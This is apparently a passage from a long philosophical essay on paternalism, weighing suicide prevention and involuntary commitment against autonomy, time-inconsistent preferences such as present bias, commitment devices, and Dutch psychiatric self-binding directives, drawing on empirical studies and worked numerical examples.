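For Arneson, B's past matters mainly because it helps predict how good the rest of his life could be. With treatment for his depression, help with his eyes and joints, and some company, the rest of his life might be quite good. But people judge each other's lives poorly, and someone who has never had arthritis may be too quick to agree that B's life is over. Tom's case gives less support to hard paternalism than it seems to, because he will soon want to live again. Anyone who thinks a person's future preferences count, as Brandt did, could justify stopping Tom without a theory of what makes life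 worthwhile.

### A rule for weighing

Those who accept that preventing a harm can outweigh the wrong of interfering could use a simple rule. They should intervene if

p·e·H > (1 − p)·W + K.

Here p is the chance that the choice is mistaken by the person's own standards, and e is how much the measure reduces the chance of the harm. H is the size of that harm, W is the wrong of overruling a settled choice, and K is the burden the measure places on the person.

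Suppose e is 0.3, H is 100, W is 20 and K is 5. If p is 0.6, the left side is 18 and the right side is 13, so intervention passes. If p is 0.3, the left side is 9 and the right side is 19, so it fails. The two sides are equal when

p = (W + K) / (eH + W) = 25/50 = 0.5.

The numbers are invented, but they show what someone would have to believe. A person's past affects p. If B has always enjoyed small pleasures and recovered well from setbacks, his despair is more likely to be misleading him.

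Effectiveness matters just as much. Without surgery B will probably die, so e might be 0.9, and with the other figures unchanged the rule permits the operation once p is above about 0.23. Confining people for five years after a suicide attempt is much harder to justify. About 5.6% of them would otherwise die by suicide in that time, so e could not exceed 0.056 even if confinement prevented every death. The rule would then require p to be almost 0.98, even before allowing for the far greater burden of five years' confinement.

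The rule counts W only when the person is not mistaken. If Cholbi is right that people are entitled to their ordinary mistakes, overruling a mistaken choice also wrongs them. Adding W in full whether or not the choice is mistaken makes the right side 25 in the first example, and the rule no longer justifies intervention even at p = 0.6. The rule also gives no clear answer for von Herbert, because a person's choice can be mistaken by her own standards only if she still has some ends to judge it by.

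### Why some people refuse to weigh

Bob has capacity and refuses a feeding tube that would save his life. If his doctor thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that he is mistaken, then with e at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the left side of the rule is 22.5 and the right side is 20. The rule would allow her to operate by force even though she believes he is probably right. A larger W would prevent this, but whenever death is at stake someone can also argue for a larger H.

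Feinberg responds by leaving Bob's own good out of the calculation. He writes of a person's life that "it belongs to him and to no one else". Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, analyses this as a claim that some reasons are invalid. On this view, when a choice is voluntary enough, the good that interference would do the chooser doesn't count in favour of interfering, even to break a tie. Harm to other people still counts, so the police could stop Bob from driving dangerously.

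Grill rejects the view. In his version of the bridge case, a calm, intelligent woman who wants to live knows the general condition of the bridge but has misjudged its strength. Observers have examined the same information more carefully and are confident the bridge will collapse. Grill thinks they should obviously stop her, even though her choice is highly voluntary by the usual standards. Feinberg can reply that with death at stake, even a small factual error makes a choice insufficiently voluntary. But then saving a patient's life is a powerful reason to treat him if his refusal falls just below the threshold for being voluntary enough, and no reason at all if it falls just above.

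Arneson attacks the idea of sovereignty itself. Feinberg compares a person's control over his life with a nation's control over its territory. But Arneson points out that nations are entitled to govern themselves even on the basis of delusions, so the comparison would seem to protect a person's involuntary choices too.

An absolute ban is hard to defend against these objections. But Bob's case shows that the weighing rule can permit far too much, especially if doctors set W at a level suited to overruling a minor choice, such as what to have for lunch.

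### Predicting suicide and preventing it

In his 2013 work on Kantian paternalism, Cholbi favoured a general permission to intervene in suicide, but he is now more sceptical. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he argues against the presumption that those who want to prevent a suicide may act without consent unless someone shows that they shouldn't. His objection is empirical. Preventing a suicide can be justified paternalistically only if the person would probably have attempted it, the measure works better than one they would accept, and it makes their life as a whole go better.

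Suicide is hard to predict because it is rare and its warning signs are common. Many people are isolated, in pain or depressed, but very few of them die by suicide. Cholbi quotes a researcher who found that experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin toss. *Suicide risk assessments* (2023) argues that hospitals should abandon standardised assessments. It objects that using them widely amounts to screening patients without following the ethical principles for screening.

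Cholbi cites a review by Fox and colleagues of more than 1,100 randomised trials. He says it found that the most common treatments, including medication and popular talking therapies, did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. However, deaths are so rare that trials can easily miss a real benefit, and a treatment may relieve someone's depression without showing up in these figures. Cholbi also reports evidence that people benefit more from help they agree to, which is a reason to offer treatment and work hard at making it acceptable to them.

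Confinement can also make a person's life worse. Cholbi mentions trauma, stigma, lost work and weaker relationships, some of which may increase the risk of suicide. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) provides the best test of this, comparing people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were assigned to different doctors by chance. Of the 424 doctors, one hospitalised only 11% of the people they evaluated and 46 hospitalised everyone, according to *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*.

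This variation let the researchers study people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. Involuntary hospitalisation raised their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and their risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%. Employment and earnings fell, and more of them began using homeless shelters, which suggests that hospitalisation disrupted their lives.

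deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the hospitalised patients may have been sicker to begin with, and that the outcomes are too rare for the size of the sample. The study's design goes a long way towards answering the first objection, because it compares people by the doctor they happened to get, as long as that really was close to chance. The second is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures. The result also applies only to judgment calls, which Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, puts at about 43% of those evaluated. It doesn't show that hospitals should release people whom every doctor would admit.

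A Swedish study by Grossmann and colleagues (2026) followed people after involuntary psychiatric care. National Elf Service's *Involuntary psychiatric patients face prolonged suicide risk post-discharge* reports that their suicide risk stayed high long after they went home. This doesn't show that being in hospital caused the risk, since these patients were probably very ill when they arrived.

Little of this evidence counts against operating on B. His doctors don't have to predict whether he will attempt suicide, because he already has, and surgery is a reliable way to keep him alive tonight. They are much less certain that his life will go well afterwards, which depends on the help he gets. The evidence counts most heavily against holding him for months.

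### Warning, delay and confinement

A warning needs the least justification because it leaves the decision with the person. Cholbi agrees with Mill that a bystander should usually do no more than warn someone who is about to cross a risky bridge. The bystander often can't tell whether the walker has made a mistake or is reasoning badly, and neither kind of walker could reasonably complain about a warning. In the weighing rule, a warning might have an e of only 0.1, but if W is 1 and K is 0.5, it passes once p exceeds about 0.14.

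Delaying a person's choice overrides them for a time, so it requires some reason to doubt that the choice is informed and voluntary, but not a conclusion that the choice is wrong. The delay is for resolving that doubt and should end once the doubt is gone. Someone who uses the time only to wait for a different answer is no longer acting on that doubt.

Operating on B gains time, but it also invades B's body. Tarasenko-Struc argues that people have a right against bodily invasion, separate from their right to make their own decisions. He thinks emergency doctors should generally treat people who have attempted suicide, because doctors can seldom establish in time whether a patient has capacity or how lasting the wish to die is. But he also thinks treating some of these patients against their will violates their right against bodily invasion, even if they have no terminal illness and no advance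 refusal. An oxygen mask invades the body less than surgery does, so it needs less justification, even when both would keep the patient alive for the same few hours.

Doctors who want to confine someone need evidence that the danger continues, that confinement will reduce it, and that help the person would accept is not enough. They need more evidence as time passes, because they have had longer to learn what the person wants. Pennsylvania's law partly reflects this. An emergency doctor can authorise up to five days in hospital, but only a court can extend the stay, first by up to 20 days and later by 90 or 180.

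If B survives the operation, his doctors can treat his depression with his agreement, look for ways to improve his sight, and put him in touch with people who might become friends. They can also ask whether he might enjoy teaching someone to restore furniture. If he refuses all of this, they can keep offering it, but they can no longer justify overriding him by saying they haven't had time to ask.

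## Preferences that reverse as the moment of choice arrives

Delaying a choice helps only if what the person says later is a better guide to what they want than what they say now. It is often hard to tell which is the better guide. For example, a woman might decide every Sunday to go to the gym on Tuesday, then go home instead every Tuesday. After a year, she has made fifty decisions to exercise and spent fifty evenings at home, and an observer could cite either as evidence of what she wants.

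If she has learned nothing new between Sunday and Tuesday, her change of preference is time inconsistency. A friend who makes her go to the gym and a friend who objects can both claim to be serving her preferences.

### Discounting and the reversal

Most people would rather have a good thing sooner than later, and this alone doesn't make them inconsistent. Economists traditionally assume that a person multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, δ, for each day she has to wait. Suppose δ is 0.9, and she can have a reward worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 12 the day after. Today the first is worth 9 to her and the second is worth 12 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 9.72, so she plans to wait. Tomorrow she will compare 10 with 12 × 0.9, or 10.8, and will still want to wait. Both values grow in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

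In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked what happens if people don't discount the future at a constant rate. He found that a person may make the best plan by her present standards and later abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Only discounting at a constant rate always prevents this.

The most common model of such reversals is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which discounts rewards by a factor δ for each day of delay and multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by an extra factor, β, that is below 1. A reward today keeps its full value, a reward tomorrow counts for βδ of its value, and a reward the day after counts for βδ². Suppose a person can have a reward of 10 tomorrow or 12 the day after, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1. Today the two rewards are worth 7 and 8.4 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. Tomorrow the smaller reward will be worth its full 10 and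 the larger still 8.4, so she will take the smaller. This extra weight on immediate rewards is called present bias.

An older model, hyperbolic discounting, divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies it to a gym membership, with k set to 1. Joining has a value of −1 now, exercising has a value of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a value of 30 one step after that. When the customer decides whether to join, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise and gets no benefit from the membership.

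### How strong present bias is

In experiments, people show little present bias about money and more about unpleasant work. In *Working over Time* (2015), the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked students to divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students chose once in advance and again on the first of the two dates, knowing they would have to carry out one of the two choices. The second time, they gave themselves about 9% fewer tasks for that day than they had planned. The researchers estimated β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, at about 0.9 for the tasks and about 0.97 when students divided cash between dates instead.

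Cash may be a poor test of present bias, because a student with savings can spend the same amount today whether the payment comes now or next month. But she feels the unpleasantness of a task while she does it. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin later offered people various wages for tedious work and estimated β at about 0.83. Participants also predicted their own future choices, and their predictions showed almost no awareness of present bias.

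These figures limit what present bias can explain. With β at 0.7, a person will abandon a plan to wait only if the later reward is less than about 43% larger than the immediate one, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. With β at 0.9, the limit is about 11%, so she would keep a plan to wait for 12 over taking 10 now. If a man takes a reward today over one that would be twice as good for him tomorrow, ordinary present bias is probably not the reason. But these figures are averages from dull tasks, and a smoker who craves a cigarette may discount much more steeply.

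Estimates of time preferences based on when people finish a task are less reliable. Someone who files her tax return on the last day may be present-biased, or she may have been busier in the earlier weeks. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that common assumptions about such circumstances can lead to widely varying estimates.

### Other causes of the same reversal

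The woman who skips the gym may not have present bias. She may have hurt her ankle on Monday, which is new information. She may have decided that fitness matters less to her than she used to think, which is a change of values. Or she may have made her plan on Sunday afternoon, when she was rested, and failed to imagine how tired she would be after work on Tuesday.

Psychologists and economists call that last mistake projection bias. A person expects her present tastes to continue even when a future state, such as hunger or tiredness, will change them. *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) describes an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The workers differed in whether they were hungry when they chose and whether they expected to be hungry at delivery. A week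 later the experimenters pretended to have lost the list and asked everyone to choose again. People who expected to be hungry at delivery picked more unhealthy snacks, which makes sense, but so did people who were hungry when they chose. Workers also changed their choice more often if their hunger had changed.

In another study, smokers named the smallest payment they would accept to put off smoking for five minutes at a later session, when they would have gone at least twelve hours without nicotine. Those who named their price after smoking as usual revised it more at the later session than those who named it while craving a cigarette. Similarly, customers who order winter clothing on a colder day are more likely to return it.

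Krügel and Uhl point out that economists who see present bias usually treat the plan as the true preference and the later choice as a lapse, while those who see projection bias do the reverse. A paternalist who wants the woman to exercise can therefore attribute Tuesday's choice to present bias, and one who wants her to rest can attribute Sunday's plan to projection bias. Krügel and Uhl warn that an economist who is free to pick the diagnosis can justify any intervention, and that the usual experiments don't test one explanation against the other.

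Her plans for later dates can help separate these explanations. If she skips the gym on Tuesday but, while still tired, plans to go next Tuesday, present bias is a good explanation. If she plans to exercise only when she is rested, projection bias is more likely. If she no longer wants to exercise on any date, she has probably changed her mind. Her friend could learn most of this by asking on Tuesday evening about the following week. However, a person can easily have more than one of these biases at once.

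### What an observer can infer

An observer who ignores time inconsistency can get a person's preferences backwards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

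One program for inferring preferences from behavior considers two kinds of time-inconsistent planner as well as consistent ones. A naive planner assumes that she will value the options later as she does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what she will do later. In a simple simulated town, Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

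If Alice's choices aren't erratic, the program infers that she is naive. It also infers that she values the café only a little more than the doughnuts, because she set out for the café but stopped at the doughnut shop. Beth's detour is harder to interpret, since she may be avoiding temptation or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed.

In a third example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues instead infers a preference for the café, though with a probability of only 59%. The researchers also showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain journeys like Alice's and Beth's. People gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving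 in to temptation or avoiding it.

The program gets this result by assuming that the person's undiscounted values are what she really prefers, and that the pull of nearby doughnuts is a distortion. Her journeys alone don't show that this assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer has to add such an assumption to the evidence.

Even with that assumption, behaviour often gives only a range of possible values. Suppose exercising on Tuesday takes the woman 7 units of effort and brings a benefit, b, the day after. On Monday she pays a fee of 0.7 to join the gym, with β at 0.7 and no other discounting. Joining is worthwhile to her if she expects to exercise and 0.7(b − 7) exceeds 0.7, so b must be above 8. On Tuesday she goes home without exercising, so 0.7b must be less than 7, which puts b below 10. An observer can conclude that b lies between 8 and 10, and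 that exercise is worth the effort by her undiscounted values.

If the observer saw only that she went home, he would know that b is below 10 but not whether it is above 7, so he couldn't tell whether exercise was worthwhile. He also needs to know β. If β were 0.5, the same behaviour would imply a benefit between 8.4 and 14. And he has to assume that she is naive, since a sophisticated planner would foresee going home and not pay to join. If β were 1, no benefit could explain her behaviour, because joining would require a benefit above 7.7 and going home would require one below 7.

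Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit. When someone discounts the future at a rate that isn't constant, even perfect knowledge of how she behaves in a given environment generally doesn't reveal enough about her rewards to identify her best course of action. "Best" is also ambiguous here, because an observer who knew every number in the gym example would still have to decide whether the person ought to exercise or go home.

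### The long-run criterion

Many economists answer that she should exercise. In an influential 1999 article, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin judged a present-biased person's welfare from a "long-run perspective", which gives equal weight to how she fares in each period. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means ignoring β. The reward of 12 is then better for her than the reward of 10, whatever she chooses when the moment comes.

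Siding with her plan to exercise on Tuesday is attractive partly because she supports it on every other day. On Sunday she prefers exercising on Tuesday, and by Thursday she will probably wish she had gone. But counting days would settle the matter only if her preference on each day deserved equal weight, and Tuesday is the day she has to make the effort. People also find it easy to recommend effort when they don't have to make it, which is a reason to give her preferences on the other six days a little less weight.

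Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, so it gives neither day's choice priority. Suppose she can have a reward of 10 immediately or a reward of size L later, and β is 0.7. If L is above about 14.3, she prefers to wait even at the last moment, so waiting is better. If L is below 10, she prefers the immediate reward even when planning ahead, so the immediate reward is better. If L is between those values, the method leaves the two options unranked, whereas waiting is better by the long-run criterion.

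With β at 0.9, the unranked range shrinks to between 10 and about 11.1. So when present bias is mild, the two approaches give different answers only when the options are nearly equal in value, and a paternalist who followed the wrong approach would do the person little harm. The difference matters most for strong temptations, such as drugs and cigarettes, where people are also most eager to intervene.

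### The inner rational agent

A policy-maker who ignores β is trying to reconstruct what someone would choose if nothing distorted their reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they develop Sugden's objection that it assumes there is a rational agent inside each person.

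Some choices are plain mistakes, as when a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. In other cases, choices are inconsistent but neither is obviously right. In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price was wrong.

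To test the idea of purification, they imagine giving an ordinary man called Joe the intelligence of Einstein, a vast memory and the self-control of Gandhi. In a cafeteria, Joe normally takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The improved Joe knows everything about the health effects of both and how much he would enjoy each. If that knowledge doesn't determine which is better for him, he can take the nearer one without violating any principle of reasoning.

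The example is about shelves, but it also counts against the long-run criterion. With perfect self-control, the woman could carry out whatever plan she thought best, but she would still have to judge how much weight an hour of comfort tonight deserves against better health next month. If she thinks tonight deserves extra weight, that isn't a lack of information or intelligence.

The objection is weaker when people disown their choices as they make them. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model with a far-sighted system and an impulsive one may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A man who says "I don't want this" while lighting a cigarette gives his friends a reason to doubt the choice, even if they don't imagine a perfect reasoner inside him.

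Thoma replies that Bernheim and Rangel's method does not need to assume an inner agent. People have desires about features of their options, such as whether a snack is cheap, healthy or tasty, and they often form an overall ranking only when they have to choose. Those desires may be too vague to settle which of two snacks is better, in which case an economist who leaves the pair unranked is describing the person accurately. Choices that stay the same in every context count because they show that one option serves the person's desires clearly better, even if she had no hidden ranking beforehand.

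An economist may still discard a choice that rests on a clear misunderstanding, as with the vegetarian who passed over the mince pies. The woman's choice on Tuesday to skip the gym usually stands, because she knows what an hour there is like and what it does for her. Her decision on Sunday to pay for another year is easier to discard, because she expects to go despite having missed fifty Tuesdays.

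Thoma adds her own worry that helping people towards their own ends by correcting their choice of means is still paternalism. Anyone who defers to people's judgement about their ends because it is theirs, and not because it is usually right, needs to explain why a mistaken judgement about means deserves less respect.

### Caring less about a later self

Another reply to the long-run criterion is that people may reasonably care less about their future. *In Search of Lost Nudges* (Lecouteux, 2015) describes an imaginary man, Oscar, who saves little when he is young because he expects a higher salary that never comes. In retirement he wishes he had saved more. Supporters of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, say that young Oscar made a mistake by his own standards and would have benefited from automatic saving.

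Lecouteux argues that this follows only on three assumptions: Oscar's true preferences must have stayed the same, the retired man must know what was in the young man's interest, and rationality must require Oscar to discount at a constant rate. The second assumption is questionable because people tend to care more about pleasures to come than about pleasures they remember. A retired man who wishes he had saved more would now get the pension, while the sacrifices that would have paid for it are decades behind him, so he may undervalue what the money did for him at twenty-five.

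Lecouteux challenges the third assumption with Parfit's idea that people are less strongly connected to their more distant selves. Suppose Oscar cares about poverty and expects to lose his ideals as he grows richer. He gives to charity now and leaves the saving to an older self he doesn't identify with. His choice isn't obviously irrational, though it may be unkind to the older Oscar.

Lecouteux also offers a formula meant to show that fading connections produce time inconsistency, but the argument is wrong. He assumes that the connection shrinks by the same proportion each year. If a euro for next year's Oscar is worth 80 cents to Oscar now, a euro for the Oscar after that is worth 64 cents. Oscar would then exchange €100 in the second year for €80 in the first, and the same 80% rate would hold between any two neighbouring years. That is constant discounting, which never produces a reversal.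 Lecouteux gets a different result because he subtracts the two values instead of dividing them.

A weaker connection to one's future self can explain these reversals if the connection falls quickly at first and then levels off, say to 70% after one year and 65% after two. Oscar would then plan to save next year and change his mind when next year came. This could apply to pensions, where decades separate the saver from the pensioner. It can't explain why people change their minds about the gym from one day to the next, because nobody becomes 30% less connected to herself in a day.

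Treating later selves as different people can also support interference. Lecouteux notes that if young Oscar takes up smoking, he may be harming the older Oscar, and Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others. Wilkinson's principle for distant selves works similarly. But the government would then be protecting one self from another, so it could no longer tell young Oscar that it was helping him do what he wanted.

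In *Future Imperfect*, Le Grand (2018) tries to justify paternalism without automatically siding with the later self. His example is Jane, an eighteen-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes. She knows that smoking is dangerous, but Le Grand thinks she can hardly imagine being sixty-five and seriously ill, so she misjudges how bad it would be. A government can compare the pleasure she would lose with the illness she would avoid and act only if the illness matters more. The same comparison could favour the present self, for instance by supporting a limit on the hours of a workaholic who is ruining her health for her future career. Le Grand doubts that uneven discounting alone would justify intervening, because he sees no clear proof that it makes a life worse overall.

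This improves on a general preference for the long run because it identifies a particular mistake that evidence about sick smokers could correct. It still relies on an official's estimate of Jane's pleasure, which is much harder to observe than lung cancer. It also assumes that Jane aims for as much well-being as possible over her lifetime. Some eighteen-year-olds would reject that aim even if they could picture old age perfectly.

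Le Grand also imagines a bargain between Present Jane and Future Jane, with the government representing Future Jane. Present Jane probably wouldn't give up smoking for nothing, so the government might borrow money to pay her to stop, then recover it later by taxing Future Jane. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, applies a related test based on whether one self could compensate the other. He finds that it can justify banning a vice whether a person discounts the future at a constant rate or hyperbolically, provided that she can't borrow as much as she would like. This approach could therefore support a ban even for a smoker whose preferences never reverse.

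### Whether inconsistency is a mistake

Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, thinks economists are too quick to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, a tendency he calls the "error error". People may value the same thing differently in different circumstances, and he regards this flexibility as a strength. A smoker who tells an interviewer that he wants to quit may be saying what he thinks the interviewer wants to hear, or momentarily forgetting how much he enjoys smoking. When the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein explained to people that their choices between bets contradicted the prices they had put on those bets, most did not want to change their answers.

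Oliver would still correct obvious misunderstandings, as when someone buys a box labelled bananas that contains peaches. He would also let governments regulate sellers who exploit people's psychology for profit. But he holds that an outsider who sees two conflicting choices usually can't tell which, if either, was wrong.

That is right about many single pairs of choices but less convincing about a series of choices that defeat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how people can make a series of decisions that badly serve concerns they have had throughout. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a customer at the front desk values joining and exercising at 1, staying away at 0, and joining and then going home at −1. She joins and then goes home. On Sunday she would rather have exercised, and on Tuesday she would rather have kept her money, so on both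 days she prefers something else to what she does.

Her friend can therefore help without deciding whether Sunday's preference or Tuesday's is the true one. Before she renews, he can show her how seldom she went last year and suggest that she pay for each visit instead. She can then still get the exercise she wanted on Sunday, without paying for the days she goes home instead.

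## Asking in advance to be overruled

The woman who plans on Sunday to exercise on Tuesday, but then goes home instead, leaves her friend to guess which choice he should support. She could spare him the guess by asking him on Sunday to make her exercise on Tuesday, whatever she says then.

The model for such requests comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and keep him there until the ship has passed, however much he begs to be released.

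### What a request adds to a record

If Ulysses had given no orders, his crew could still have reasonably inferred that he would want them to hold him back, because they had known for years how badly he wanted to get home. But they would have been choosing for him between an old wish and a present plea. They didn't have to make that choice, because he foresaw the plea and told them what to do about it.

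A request can also settle how far other people may go. The woman's fifty Sundays of planning to exercise show that she would like to do it, but not that she would let her friend nag her, let alone carry her to the car. She may want to exercise and still prefer to make her own mistakes. If she asks for help, nobody has to rely on hypothetical consent.

The difficulty is that people can usually withdraw their consent. A patient who agrees on Monday to an operation may refuse it on Tuesday, and the surgeon must then stop. Ulysses gives up this power only for a short time, and he knows what the danger is, when it will end and what he will say, which is more than most people know when they ask others to bind them.

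### Savings, cigarettes and gym visits

Economists have tested milder versions, called commitment devices, in which people make their own later choices harder or more expensive. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank on an account that locked customers' savings until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

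Someone who locks up her savings may be protecting them from other people as well as from herself. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that being offered the account gave women more say in household decisions, and suggests that sole control of the account was part of its appeal. A woman who wants a reason to refuse her relatives a loan may have no trouble resisting temptation herself.

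In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Philippine smokers a harsher contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test. If they failed, their deposits went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who didn't, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer made no difference to people who declined it, about 27 of every 100 who signed passed because of the contract (3/11).

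Savers can also lose money by signing up. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings account that let low-income customers choose their own instalments and the penalty for missing them. Savings rose a lot on average, but 55% of customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

Suppose an instalment costs a customer 10 today and brings her 12 later. If present bias makes her count later benefits at 0.7 of their value, the 12 feels like 8.4 when the payment is due, so she will pay only if the penalty for missing it is more than 1.6. But if she thinks she counts later benefits at 0.8, she will expect any penalty above 0.4 to be enough, and may set it at 1 to be safe. When the day comes, she skips the payment and loses 1, which leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the account. She sincerely wanted to be bound, but underestimated the penalty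 she needed.

Others who sign may have no clear wish to be bound. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 people contracts that penalized them for going to the gym too seldom and paid them nothing for going. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, and hardly anybody has a reason to want both. The share would also have been about half if people had decided on each offer by tossing a coin.

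People's time inconsistency had little to do with whether they signed the contracts. When Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of it, demand for the contracts fell, perhaps because more people saw that they would fail and pay the penalty. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts made customers worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

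A signature on a form is therefore weak evidence that someone wants others to hold her to it. Her friend would learn more by asking what she expects to say on Tuesday, and whether she would still want him to insist. Such evidence matters much more when she could end up in a locked ward than when she could only lose a deposit.

### Psychiatric self-binding directives

People with bipolar disorder are often well for long periods between episodes of mania or depression. During an episode, someone may act against values she has held for years and refuse treatment she would normally accept. She can write a self-binding directive while she is well, asking doctors to overrule such a refusal in circumstances she describes.

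The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. According to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, someone must assess the patient's decision-making capacity when she writes the directive. She has to state what should trigger it, what care she wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, when the directive expires and whom to contact. According to the *Factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring* (2020) from the Dutch care provider Fivoor, the patient, the clinician responsible for her care and the medical director all sign it. When she falls ill, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

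She must meet the same conditions to change or cancel the directive as she did to write it. If she could cancel it simply by objecting, it would fail when she needed it. German law, by contrast, lets patients revoke advance refusals of treatment without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because a patient who revokes a refusal is accepting care, so a mistake is less dangerous.

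### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK surveyed people on its mailing list. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 77% of the 932 respondents with the disorder thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, and 10% did not. They also analysed the reasons 565 respondents gave. Among supporters, 89% mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One wrote that she wants to die when she is depressed and doesn't when she is well, so it would be unfair for doctors to accept a refusal that came from the depression.

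Her comment is relevant to the family's argument that someone who suddenly wants to die probably still prefers to live. Her relatives have to infer this from the fact that she wore a seatbelt and planned holidays, but she has been through the change before and can describe what it was like both when she wanted to die and when she didn't.

Some opponents denied that illness makes their choices invalid. One enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but expected a psychiatrist to push for treating the mania as well as the depression. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed a right to make bad decisions.

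The 77% probably overstates how many people want to be treated by force. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who gave reasons were mostly white and well educated. Respondents first read that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, then answered a question about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with. The question didn't mention force, so somebody who wanted doctors to respect a refusal of a particular drug could also have answered yes. But many respondents had experienced compulsory care. Doctors had detained 36% of the supporters who gave reasons, compared with 25% of the opponents, so detention had not generally turned people against the idea.

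### How the Dutch law works in practice

Few people use the Dutch law. According to the Ministry of Health's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024), prosecutors registered 250 new directives in 2023. Courts made 15,655 decisions that year on authorising compulsory psychiatric care, of which about three a month were based on a directive.

In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Patients valued having some control over what would happen to them. One said that under ordinary rules doctors couldn't admit her until she was dangerous, and she never became dangerous enough. A psychologist described a patient whose recovery could take twice as long if medication started late. Some patients never needed compulsory treatment, because the directive reassured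 them enough to continue treatment voluntarily.

The failures were mostly practical. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward didn't learn of the directive for a week. Another patient's sister phoned to say that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. In a third case everyone agreed that treatment should begin, but the court's authorisation, which should have taken three days, did not come in time.

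Nearly everyone van Melle and colleagues interviewed had chosen to write a directive or helped someone to write one, so they were likely to favour the idea. This makes the complaints about procedure more telling. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) also describes heavy paperwork under the current law, which took effect in 2020 and which critics have called a "bureaucratic monster".

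To remedy this, the Dutch government has proposed a bill amending the law. According to its explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting*, the bill would shorten the court procedure for people with directives and let compulsory care begin temporarily before the court decides. The government opened the bill to consultation in March 2025, and the patients' organisation MIND (2025) was among those that commented. The change would help people who become ill within days, but a judge would check the decision only after staff had begun to act on it.

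### If the later self still has capacity

Binding a later self is easier to defend in bipolar disorder than in dementia, because the person who signed usually recovers. Someone who comes out of a manic episode can look at what her doctors did and rewrite her instructions, which Margo could never do with her imagined directive. One Dutch patient said she had learned more each time she fell ill and had added details about which drugs she wanted. A request renewed after three episodes is much better evidence of a settled preference than a first attempt.

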